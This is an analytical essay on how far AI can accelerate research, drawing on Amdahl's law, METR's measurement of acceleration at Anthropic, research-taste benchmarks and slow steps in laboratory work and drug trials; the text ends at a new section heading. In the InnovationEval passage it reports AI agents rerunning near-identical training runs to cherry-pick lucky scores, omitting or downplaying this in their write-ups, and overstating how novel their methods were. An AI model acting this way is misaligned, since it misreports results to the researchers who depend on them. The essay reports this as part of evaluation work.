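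The breadth of automation is also at issue in a dispute over *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that the scenario's speed-ups don't allow enough for slow steps. The follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, concedes that the first piece misunderstood what the scenario meant by a "superhuman AI researcher", but still finds the highest speed-ups hard to believe. If AI could do every task that human researchers do, human work would no longer slow research down, and the remaining limit would be the experiments.

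How quickly a bottleneck eases depends on what people have to change. Forethought reports that elasticity estimates are higher over longer periods, closer to r = 0, and cites Charles Jones's explanation that firms need time to invent methods suited to a new mix of inputs. Forethought argues that fast-thinking AI could make that adjustment in days or weeks. This is plausible where the adjustment requires only new software and plans. A biology laboratory would also have to buy instruments, train technicians, find space and get approvals, and software couldn't do most of that work.

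In 1967, Amdahl noted that computer designers had overcome one bottleneck after another, and he expected them to overcome the current ones eventually. But he also observed that it is hard to foresee how they will do so, because if it were easy they would already have done it.

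## Is AI research closer to software work or to experimental science?

AI research falls between software work and experimental science. Its experiments run on computers, so an agent can carry out every step. But the experiments tie up expensive chips, sometimes for weeks, and their results vary by chance. AI companies and outside evaluators have begun to measure how much AI speeds this research up, so there is some evidence on whether these bottlenecks limit the speedup.

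### What it costs to test an idea

Programming is only part of AI research, because researchers also have to find out whether their ideas work. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks, in six categories, that make up research at a leading AI company, and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5.

Suppose a researcher thinks that a new mix of training data will raise a model's score by one point. Training starts from random numbers and usually goes through the data in random order, so two runs of the same script rarely get the same score. If scores typically vary by about a point from run to run, one run with each mix can't reliably show a one-point gain. Eight runs with each would leave an uncertainty of about half a point in the difference, just enough to detect a gain of one point. Detecting a gain of half a point would take 32 runs with each. An AI agent can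 write the script in minutes, but that doesn't reduce the number of runs.

Researchers save money by testing ideas on small models first, but experiments still use most of the computing. Epoch AI has estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs.

Buying more chips helps less than it might seem. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, point out that a bigger cluster allows more experiments at once, while more time allows more rounds of learning from the results. A researcher who needs Monday's result to plan Tuesday's experiment can't replace two days on one cluster with one day on two clusters. AI agents also need chips, so a company short of them has to choose between running more agents and running more experiments. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

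### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed public measurement of how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, spent eleven weeks inside the company interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

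METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

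When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is measurement error, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Recent internal models make that argument hard to defend, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

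METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". On this account, the acceleration comes mostly from AI helping researchers, not replacing them. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

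Readers can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. The redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would most want to see. METR took no payment from Anthropic. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from the company, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. METR's guess of 80 percent deserves some weight because its staff saw the data, but the published evidence shows only that scores on well-specified tasks rose faster.

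Anthropic had been more cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's August report described the gain from AI as significant but short of a doubling. METR read the private version of that report and calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97, close to the threshold of two in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

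Some well-informed forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Why doubled progress may require tenfold labour

Twice the progress is a much smaller gain than the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling progress still implies a very large labour uplift (how many times more research work people get done with AI help than without it). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

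The argument starts from effective compute, the amount of computing used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Developers call an algorithmic improvement a compute multiplier, because doubling training efficiency has the same effect as doubling the chips. Since effective compute is a product, the growth rates of its two factors add. Suppose that chips and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of growth per year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while chips still contribute one, algorithms must contribute three, or three times as much as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the old growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to 2 to 3 times because METR's figures are uncertain.

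Researchers need both thinking and experiments to find better algorithms. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that output is the square root of their product, which is the case r = 0 in the economists' formula. If the supply of experiments keeps to its old trend, researchers must do four times as much thinking to double their output and nine times as much to triple it.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the same uplift produces less progress each month. Anthropic's hiring made up for this at the old pace but not at the new one, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice its former speed. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift is perhaps tenfold, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

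A tenfold uplift is a much bigger gain than giving every researcher nine assistants, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done per hour as one person. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else.

The answer depends heavily on how well thinking can replace experiments. The table shows how much more thinking researchers would need, based on the economists' formula. The calculation gives thinking and experiments equal weight and does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

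| r | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 times the thinking | 6.3 | 9 |
| −0.2 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12 |
| −0.4 | 5.2 | 11 | 22 |
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | Unlimited | Impossible | Impossible |

The bottom row is evidence about bottlenecks. If Anthropic's algorithms improved 2.5 times as fast because of AI thinking, Amdahl's law with equal weights, which caps the gain at two, doesn't describe AI research. Amdahl's law could still hold if experiments had less than 40 percent of the weight, or if Anthropic's supply of experiments grew faster than its old trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but the published figures don't show how compute for experiments changed.

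Anthropic's staff say they get about 12 times as much done with the company's internal models, and Cotra finds the match with the calculation surprisingly good. The match would be better support if staff surveys were more reliable. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's earlier research also showed that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

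A randomised experiment avoids that problem. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot measures only the gain from a newer model over an older one, so it can't confirm a tenfold total uplift. The task also had a clear measure of success, which most AI research tasks lack.

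### Google's different answer

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses whether a similar acceleration is happening in the company's own work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, saw no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google credited that to more compute and organisational investment.

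Google's public remarks have been less consistent. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Google was citing the pace of its Flash releases, its smaller models, as a sign of progress in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. The larger Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had expected to ship in June, still wasn't out. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). A steady index is better evidence than an interview, though the newest models may have changed the situation in the weeks between the two.

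Google and Anthropic could both be right. If people have to contribute to 88 percent of code changes, their time may still limit the whole process, and Anthropic may have got further in removing that limit. But similar results were also explained differently. Both companies had at least one model that scored above the old trend. Google attributed its gain to compute and investment, while METR ruled out training compute and attributed most of Anthropic's gain to AI. An outsider would need both companies' internal data to tell whether their research differs or only the explanations do.

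### What agents can do when there is a score to improve

Both sets of figures describe people working with AI. Researchers have also tested AI agents working alone, and the agents do best when they have a number to raise or lower.

Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, has some problems of this kind. Public benchmarks measure failures such as deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (in which users get a model to ignore its rules). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, describes agents that proposed training methods and data to reduce ten such failures while keeping a model's general ability largely intact. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

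The agents' best methods also did better than those that 28 experienced researchers devised for the same benchmarks. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't help. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, since the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't try out their methods and revise them, and much of a researcher's skill lies in that revision.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested revision directly. Their benchmark, TasteVal, measures how well a researcher designs experiments and interprets the results for a given problem, which is one part of research taste. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent writes the code, runs the experiment on a single H100 (an Nvidia chip common in AI research) and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours of computing. Because every model works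 with the same coding agent, a model can only get better results by making better choices.

Twenty-four human experts attempted the same eight tasks as the models, with at least two experts per task, and the best human attempt at each task was the standard. If the expert reached a score after 40 hours of computing and a model reached it after 20, the model has a compute multiplier of two. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about one-thirtieth as much per run as an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier took 14 months to double before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

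This is direct evidence that better thinking can replace experiments, because a researcher with a multiplier of two learns as much from one chip-hour as the expert learned from two. Models now reach an expert's result much sooner, but their final scores, which ignore how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, so real research may well be harder for the models.

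### What happens when the agents need a new idea

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which asks an agent to discover a technique as good as one that human researchers recently published, without seeing their paper. In the first version, the human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on, no internet access, and 3,000 GPU-hours each, equivalent to 125 days on one GPU.

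Neither Fable 5 nor Sol came close to matching SDPO's gain. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared scores after similar running times and counted only the parts of the method that the task allowed. Sol also seems to have copied its method from earlier work.

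When their ideas failed, both agents took advantage of chance by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the good results. If a worthless method's scores vary by about a point from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true score. The agents' records show that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. A human researcher would therefore have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents saved.

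Knowing the answer helped less than Epoch expected. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, had apparently seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but neither model matched the original result. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, is still a bottleneck. The test covered only one technique and a handful of agents, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. But the agents failed at computational experiments, where working digitally should have been an advantage.

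The same difficulty appears in research that has no single score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes "shadow evaluations", in which an agent takes on the central question of a strong unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The team did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The team's conclusion is the title of AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may prefer an answer that resembles their own. But they have spent months on the question, so they are better placed than most reviewers to notice a weak answer.

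### Whether models can tell good research from bad

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of what to work on, and models are much weaker at that part of research taste. In *TASTE* (2026), Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance and the paper's estimate of 77 percent for people. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

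With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would often score five points above or below 50 percent, so a score slightly below chance probably means nothing. It is more telling that newer models show no clear improvement, because they are much better at nearly everything else. But TASTE has a weakness as a test of judgement because, as Jaffe and Sherburn note, it scores models against experts' preferences rather than how the research turned out. A model that was right to disagree with the experts would lose marks.

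*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, and compared these with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals covered many of the same tasks and methods as the papers but rarely matched their specific approaches. Because a proposal that nobody pursued might still have been worth pursuing, the study also asked experts to review proposals without knowing who wrote them. The experts marked the AI proposals down most for their chances of success, and gave the lowest marks to those that matched no human paper.

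Models therefore seem to choose experiments well but projects poorly. The speed of feedback probably explains part of this, as it does in programming. An agent finds out within hours whether an experiment raised a score, but it may take years to find out whether a project was worthwhile.

### Whether chips will cap the speed-up

Even AI agents with excellent research taste would need chips to test their ideas. Sceptics argue that machine learning is an empirical subject, so beyond a certain point extra thinking doesn't help until more experiments finish. Researchers find the best improvements first, so each later one takes more experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would speed up for a while and then slow down.

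Tom Davidson, in his Forethought paper on compute bottlenecks, replies that the scarce input is experiments, not chips. When researchers make their algorithms twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Faster thinking would therefore also increase the supply of experiments, whereas the sceptic assumes that one of the two inputs stays fixed.

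A sceptic can answer that only large experiments count, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Better algorithms don't increase the number of large experiments, since companies use the gains to build larger models. Davidson responds that researchers may learn to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. Davidson also points out that over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible large experiments fell. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithms should have improved more slowly, and Davidson sees no such slowdown. This historical argument is good, but it shows only that companies haven't yet reached the point where small experiments stop being informative.

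Davidson also checks what the economists' formula implies. With equal weights and r = −0.4, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers couldn't make algorithms improve more than about six times as fast as they do today. Davidson finds any ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, because with today's chips such researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop unpromising ones early, and make every part of the software more efficient. The economists' estimates come largely from manufacturing, and a factory that makes washing machines has much less room for such savings. Davidson concludes that r for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0, and puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent.

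This reasoning rests on judgement about what is plausible. Davidson supports it with thin evidence, a survey in which eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. The choice between r = −0.2 and r = 0 also matters earlier than Davidson thinks. Davidson expects it to matter little until the supply of thinking has grown by a factor of about 100,000, but at a factor of 1,000 the formula already gives a speed-up of 10 if r = −0.2 and 32 if r = 0, a difference that anyone preparing for rapid AI progress would care about.

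In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale try to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. When researchers' pay rises relative to the price of computing, a company will use more computing per researcher, and the size of that shift gives the elasticity. As computing became much cheaper relative to pay over this period, the companies bought so much more of it that pay shrank as a share of their research spending. This pattern gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means computing and researchers replace each other easily and neither is a bottleneck.

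The same purchases lead to the opposite conclusion if the input is the number of large experiments instead of the amount of computing. Whitfill and Wu define a large experiment by the size of the company's own training runs, which grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to pay, even as chips became cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments rather than pay, as buyers do when something becomes more expensive but is hard to replace. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, more thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

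Neither estimate is secure. Without yearly figures for research computing, both rely on the assumption that every company spent a third as much on it as on training every year. That ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research computing as on training that year, perhaps because Epoch counts only the final runs as training. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the method relies on changes over time. But if companies gradually moved computing from training to experiments, both estimates could be wrong. The estimate for large experiments is especially vulnerable, because the assumption holds the number of those experiments constant even if it changed.

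Anthropic's recent progress is evidence against an elasticity of zero. If extra thinking achieved nothing without more large experiments, AI assistance could hardly have caused most of a doubling, unless Anthropic was also running many more of those experiments. The company has the data to check whether it was.

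## What sets the pace of physical experiments?

Better algorithms let AI developers run more tests on the same chips, but no software makes a culture of cells grow faster. Some of the waiting in physical experiments comes from natural processes like this, and the rest comes from equipment, money and rules, which people can change.

### Latency and throughput

Latency is the time one experiment takes to give a result, and throughput is the number of experiments a laboratory finishes in a given time. If a cell culture takes a week to grow, going from one incubator to ten raises throughput from one culture a week to ten, but latency is still a week.

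A laboratory that runs N experiments in parallel, each taking time L, has a throughput of N/L. Buying more machines raises N but doesn't change L. A project with R rounds, each depending on the result of the previous one, takes at least R × L, however many machines the laboratory owns. More machines shorten the wait only when samples are queuing for the existing ones.

Robots that work around the clock mostly increase throughput, the number of results per day, but reports of faster laboratories often mix this with latency, the wait for any one result. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) reviews published speed-ups, including an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, 16 at a time. A chemist needs about half a day per experiment, so the review counts this as a speed-up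 of about 40. But the system ran 43 groups of experiments, so each group took about four and a half hours, or longer if the groups overlapped. Anyone waiting for one particular result would have waited at least about as long as before.

Extra throughput can still save time when researchers can list all the options in advance. To find the lowest effective dose among 1,000 possible doses, a team could test ten widely spaced doses, then ten within the gap where the effect first appears, then ten within the smaller gap that remains. That takes 30 tests and three rounds. With enough plates, the team could test all 1,000 doses at once and finish in one round. But some questions arise only from an earlier answer. In the Robin project, nobody had a reason to sequence RNA from cells treated with Y-27632 until a test had shown that the drug worked.

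### Waits set by nature

Chemists and materials scientists have some of the shortest waits, and some of those are longer than necessary because of convention. Sintering, or heating a powder until its grains fuse, usually takes two to six hours, but one automated platform in the review by Hebenstreit and colleagues cut it to ten minutes. Making a molecule can take much longer than testing it, because chemists build complex molecules through a series of reactions, each using the product of the one before. Coley notes that some molecules take months or years to make.

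Biologists have to wait for cells to grow even when they aren't studying growth. To copy a piece of DNA, they usually put it into the bacterium *E. coli* and let the bacteria multiply. According to Nahas in *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, colonies take a night to appear and another 24 hours to grow in liquid, so a round of copying takes at least three days. *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes at best. HeLa cells, a fast-growing line of human cancer cells, take 17 hours to divide, and cells taken directly from living tissue can take weeks to spread across a flask.

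Cells are hard to speed up because they spend much of their time building their own machinery. A bacterial ribosome, the structure that makes a cell's proteins, itself contains about 7,500 amino acids of protein. A ribosome adds about 15 amino acids a second, so it takes more than eight minutes to make the protein for one new ribosome. Biologists have tried removing genes that a cell seems not to need, but the latest stripped-down version of one bacterium takes twice as long to divide as earlier versions.

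Switching to another organism has worked better. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium, divides in under ten minutes and forms colonies in six hours, while *E. coli* needs at least 14. The chemist David Liu's laboratory achieved a much bigger speedup in evolving proteins, according to Harvard Magazine's *Evolution unleashed* (2016). Each round of evolution starts from the best proteins of the last, so running more flasks in parallel can't replace rounds, and 100 rounds used to take two years. Liu's group put the protein's gene into a virus that copies itself every ten minutes and could then run a thousand rounds in six weeks.

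Liu's group could do this because it wanted a better protein and didn't care which organism carried the gene. A researcher studying how a disease develops in a mouse or a person has no faster substitute that answers quite the same question. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and Blekhman adds that some mouse models of disease give no result until the animals have aged. In people, Alzheimer's disease develops over decades.

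Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. But McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes him as saying that waiting for cells and reactions can take days or weeks, "with no obvious way to speed it up".

### Waits that people create

Laboratories also wait for deliveries, shared instruments and permission. One protein-engineering project that Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed took six months, including shipping delays. Its researchers thought better planning could have cut that to two months, and continuous operation could have cut it to one or two weeks. The average time for ethics approval ranges from 50 to 138 days. Reviewers may work for only a small part of such a wait. In one study, peer review of papers took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each round.

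Organisations can pay to remove many of these delays. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from designing a drug with AI to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs. The company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and put vets on standby. Even so, data from a 24-hour cycle can show only effects that appear within a day.

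Hebenstreit and colleagues apply Amdahl's law to a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work, including three months of biological processes that can't be sped up. If AI makes only the thinking 100 times faster, the project takes about 12 months. If robots also make the other nine months of laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, 83 percent of which is spent waiting for the biological processes. This tenfold speed-up depends on that wait being short. If biological processes took nine of the 12 laboratory months instead of three, the project would take 9.4 months with the same improvements, which is less than four times faster.

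The factor of 25 may also be too high. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers to compare their figures with projects the researchers had led, and seven thought the figure for carrying out experiments was too high. Those projects had taken six years on average, with 73 percent of the time spent on desk work. Faster thinking could therefore help such researchers a great deal at first, even if lab work soon limited further gains.

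### Rentosertib, from target to Phase 3

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. On 9 September 2026, the company announced that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

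AI helped most at the start. In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024), one program ranked possible targets using data from patients' tissue, known interactions between proteins, and the scientific literature. The top-ranked target was TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had tried to block in this disease. A second program designed molecules to fit a pocket in the enzyme, and chemists made and tested a selection. The first good ones blocked TNIK strongly but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast, so the team revised them until it had a candidate.

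That took just under 18 months and cost about $2.6 million, according to Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022). The company puts the industry average at 2.5 to 4 years, and *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, gives 3 to 5 years. The table shows the whole timeline, with planned dates from the company's July briefing, as reported in Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026).

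| Stage | Dates | Months | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the drug | Mid-2019 to December 2020 | 18 | Making and testing molecules |
| Safety studies and a tiny first dose in eight volunteers | December 2020 to February 2022 | 14 | Animal studies |
| Phase 1, in healthy volunteers | February 2022 to April 2023 | 14 | Raising the dose one group at a time, then preparing Phase 2a |
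| Phase 2a, 71 patients | April 2023 to August 2024 | 16 | Finding patients, then 12 weeks of treatment each |
| Between trials | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 | Analysis, talks with regulators and planning |
| Phase 3, 320 patients | September 2026 to December 2029 (planned) | 39 | Finding patients, then 52 weeks of treatment each |
| Application and approval | December 2029 to September 2030 (planned) | 9 | Preparing the application and review by regulators |

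The whole process would take 135 months, or just over 11 years. If AI saved between 12 and 42 months in the first stage, it made the project about 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the design stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Doing the first stage in a single day would have saved another year and a half, making the project a further 1.15 times as fast.

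Most of the drug's development time isn't spent waiting on biology. Each patient in Phase 2a took the drug for 12 weeks, but the trial lasted 16 months. The longest single delay so far was the 25 months between the end of that trial and the first dose in Phase 3, although the company also had a smaller American trial under way. In Phase 3 the company expects to need about 50 hospitals and 26 months to enrol 320 patients, which is one patient per hospital every four months. With 100 hospitals, enrolment might take 13 months and the trial would finish a year sooner. Adding hospitals shortens the trial here because it can't finish until all the patients have enrolled. But every hospital costs money, and the disease is rare enough that trials compete for patients.

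The year of treatment is harder to shorten. In the 12-week Phase 2a trial, the 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on a placebo lost 20. The groups were small and the uncertainty was large. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives a likely range of 11 to 186 millilitres gained for the drug, and 116 lost to 76 gained for the placebo. A larger trial of the same length could measure the change more precisely, but it couldn't show whether the benefit lasts for a year or whether harm appears later.

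AI has also given Insilico more drugs to test at once. By July 2026 the company had nominated 31 candidates, and regulators had cleared 13 for human trials, according to its announcement of the Phase 3 programme (Insilico Medicine, 2026). But each drug still has to go through the stages in the table, and only rentosertib has reached Phase 3.

### Thousands of measurements at once

Outsiders can easily overestimate how slow laboratory work is. Owl Posting's *Wet-lab innovations will lead the AI revolution in biology* argues that a cleverly designed experiment can yield tens of thousands or even millions of measurements. Its author calls the post a persuasive essay and works at Dyno Therapeutics, which relies on such methods, but the methods are well established.

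In a pooled screen, researchers make thousands of variants of a molecule, attach a different DNA tag to each and mix them in one tube. They then test the whole mixture at once, for example by pouring it over a target protein and washing away everything that doesn't stick. Finally, they sequence the remaining tags and count them. If a tag made up 0.01 percent of the mixture before the test and 0.1 percent afterwards, its variant stuck at ten times the average rate. The counting is cheap because sequencing is. According to McCarty, reading a human genome cost $100 million in 2001 and $700 in 2021.

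Dyno does something similar in living animals to learn which carriers deliver gene therapy into cells. Other laboratories shrink their experiments and run them side by side, often in plastic plates with 96, 384 or 1,536 wells. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a system that uses images to choose bacterial colonies and isolates 2,000 an hour, more than 20 times the manual rate.

The cost of writing DNA still limits some experiments. McCarty puts the price at about ten cents per base, and it has not fallen since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 bases, so the DNA for one design costs about $300, and for 1,000 designs about $300,000.

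These methods suit questions with a known set of options and an answer that researchers can measure quickly, such as which molecule binds to a target or which mutation makes an enzyme work faster. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* describes the same limits for directed evolution, the family of methods that Liu's virus belongs to. Directed evolution needs a defined set of changes to try and a measurable sign of progress, so it doesn't carry over to research whose goal can't be defined that way.

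Pooling doesn't work when an experiment measures a property of the whole body. A mouse can carry ten thousand variants in different cells, but its lifespan, blood pressure and memory can't be measured separately for each variant. To test whether drugs extend life, researchers need a separate group of mice for each drug, and then have to wait for the mice to die. Trials in people have the same limit, since each patient has only one course of disease.

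Engineers can test hundreds of battery liquids in small wells, but checking that a finished battery survives 1,000 charges at two hours each still takes about 83 days. Charging it faster saves time but may wear it out in a different way. Small tests can also miss dangers that appear at larger scale. A reaction that is safe in a droplet can overheat in a factory tank, because a large volume loses heat more slowly.

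This may be part of why cheap measurement hasn't led to equally fast progress in medicine. In an essay on biomedical progress, Markov Bio argues that basic biology has accelerated but the development of treatments hasn't sped up to match. Coley similarly argues that in automated chemistry, the number of experiments matters less than how much faster chemists learn from them.

### Which delays can people remove?

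Depending on the field, the main limit on the pace of experiments is nature, equipment and money, or rules. The table ranks eight fields, starting with those where nature limits the pace least. The ranking is a rough judgement, and projects within a field vary widely.

| Field | Nature | Equipment and money | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online psychology | Weak: people answer within hours or days | Weak | Strong: approval can take longer than the study |
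| Testing chemical reactions | Weak: minutes to hours | Strong: robots, plates and reagents | Weak |
| New materials and devices | Weak for making a sample, strong for testing how long it lasts | Strong | Weak in the laboratory |
| Bacteria and proteins | Moderate: about three days per round | Strong: DNA and screening | Weak, except for dangerous microbes |
| Human cells | Strong: days to weeks | Moderate | Moderate when the cells come from patients |
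| Animal disease | Strong: weeks to years | Moderate: animals and staff | Moderate: approval for each protocol |
| Clinical trials | Strong: up to a year or more of treatment | Strong: hospitals and recruitment | Strong |
| Ageing and slow diseases | Very strong: years to decades | Moderate | Strong in people |

A chemistry laboratory that tests reactions can raise its throughput by buying more machines, and AI that uses them well would increase the return on that spending. Forecasts of rapid progress in physical science are most believable for fields like this, where results take hours and most of the delay comes from a shortage of equipment and staff.

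Rules that slow experiments can be changed without new equipment, and AI could do much of the paperwork. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked experts about ethics approval, and four of the seven who answered thought a hundredfold speed-up was plausible. But some slow procedures protect people. In Phase 1 drug trials, doctors raise the dose one group at a time so that a harmful dose reaches only a few volunteers. Testing all the doses at once would remove that protection.

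When a natural process is slow, researchers can sometimes measure an earlier sign of the result. In the Phase 2a trial of rentosertib, blood levels of COL1A1, a protein involved in making scar tissue, fell most in patients on the highest dose, and patients with larger falls tended to have larger gains in lung capacity. If a blood test at 12 weeks reliably predicted lung capacity a year later, future trials could be much shorter. But to establish that, researchers first have to give patients the drug, test their blood and follow them for the full year.

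## How much laboratory skill can be written down or given to a robot?

Physical experiments are slow partly because they involve waiting and partly because someone has to carry them out properly. Scientists learn much of the skill this takes at the bench, by watching colleagues and making mistakes, so an AI system may not find it in text and a robot may have to acquire it some other way.

### Polanyi's idea and a laser that nobody could copy

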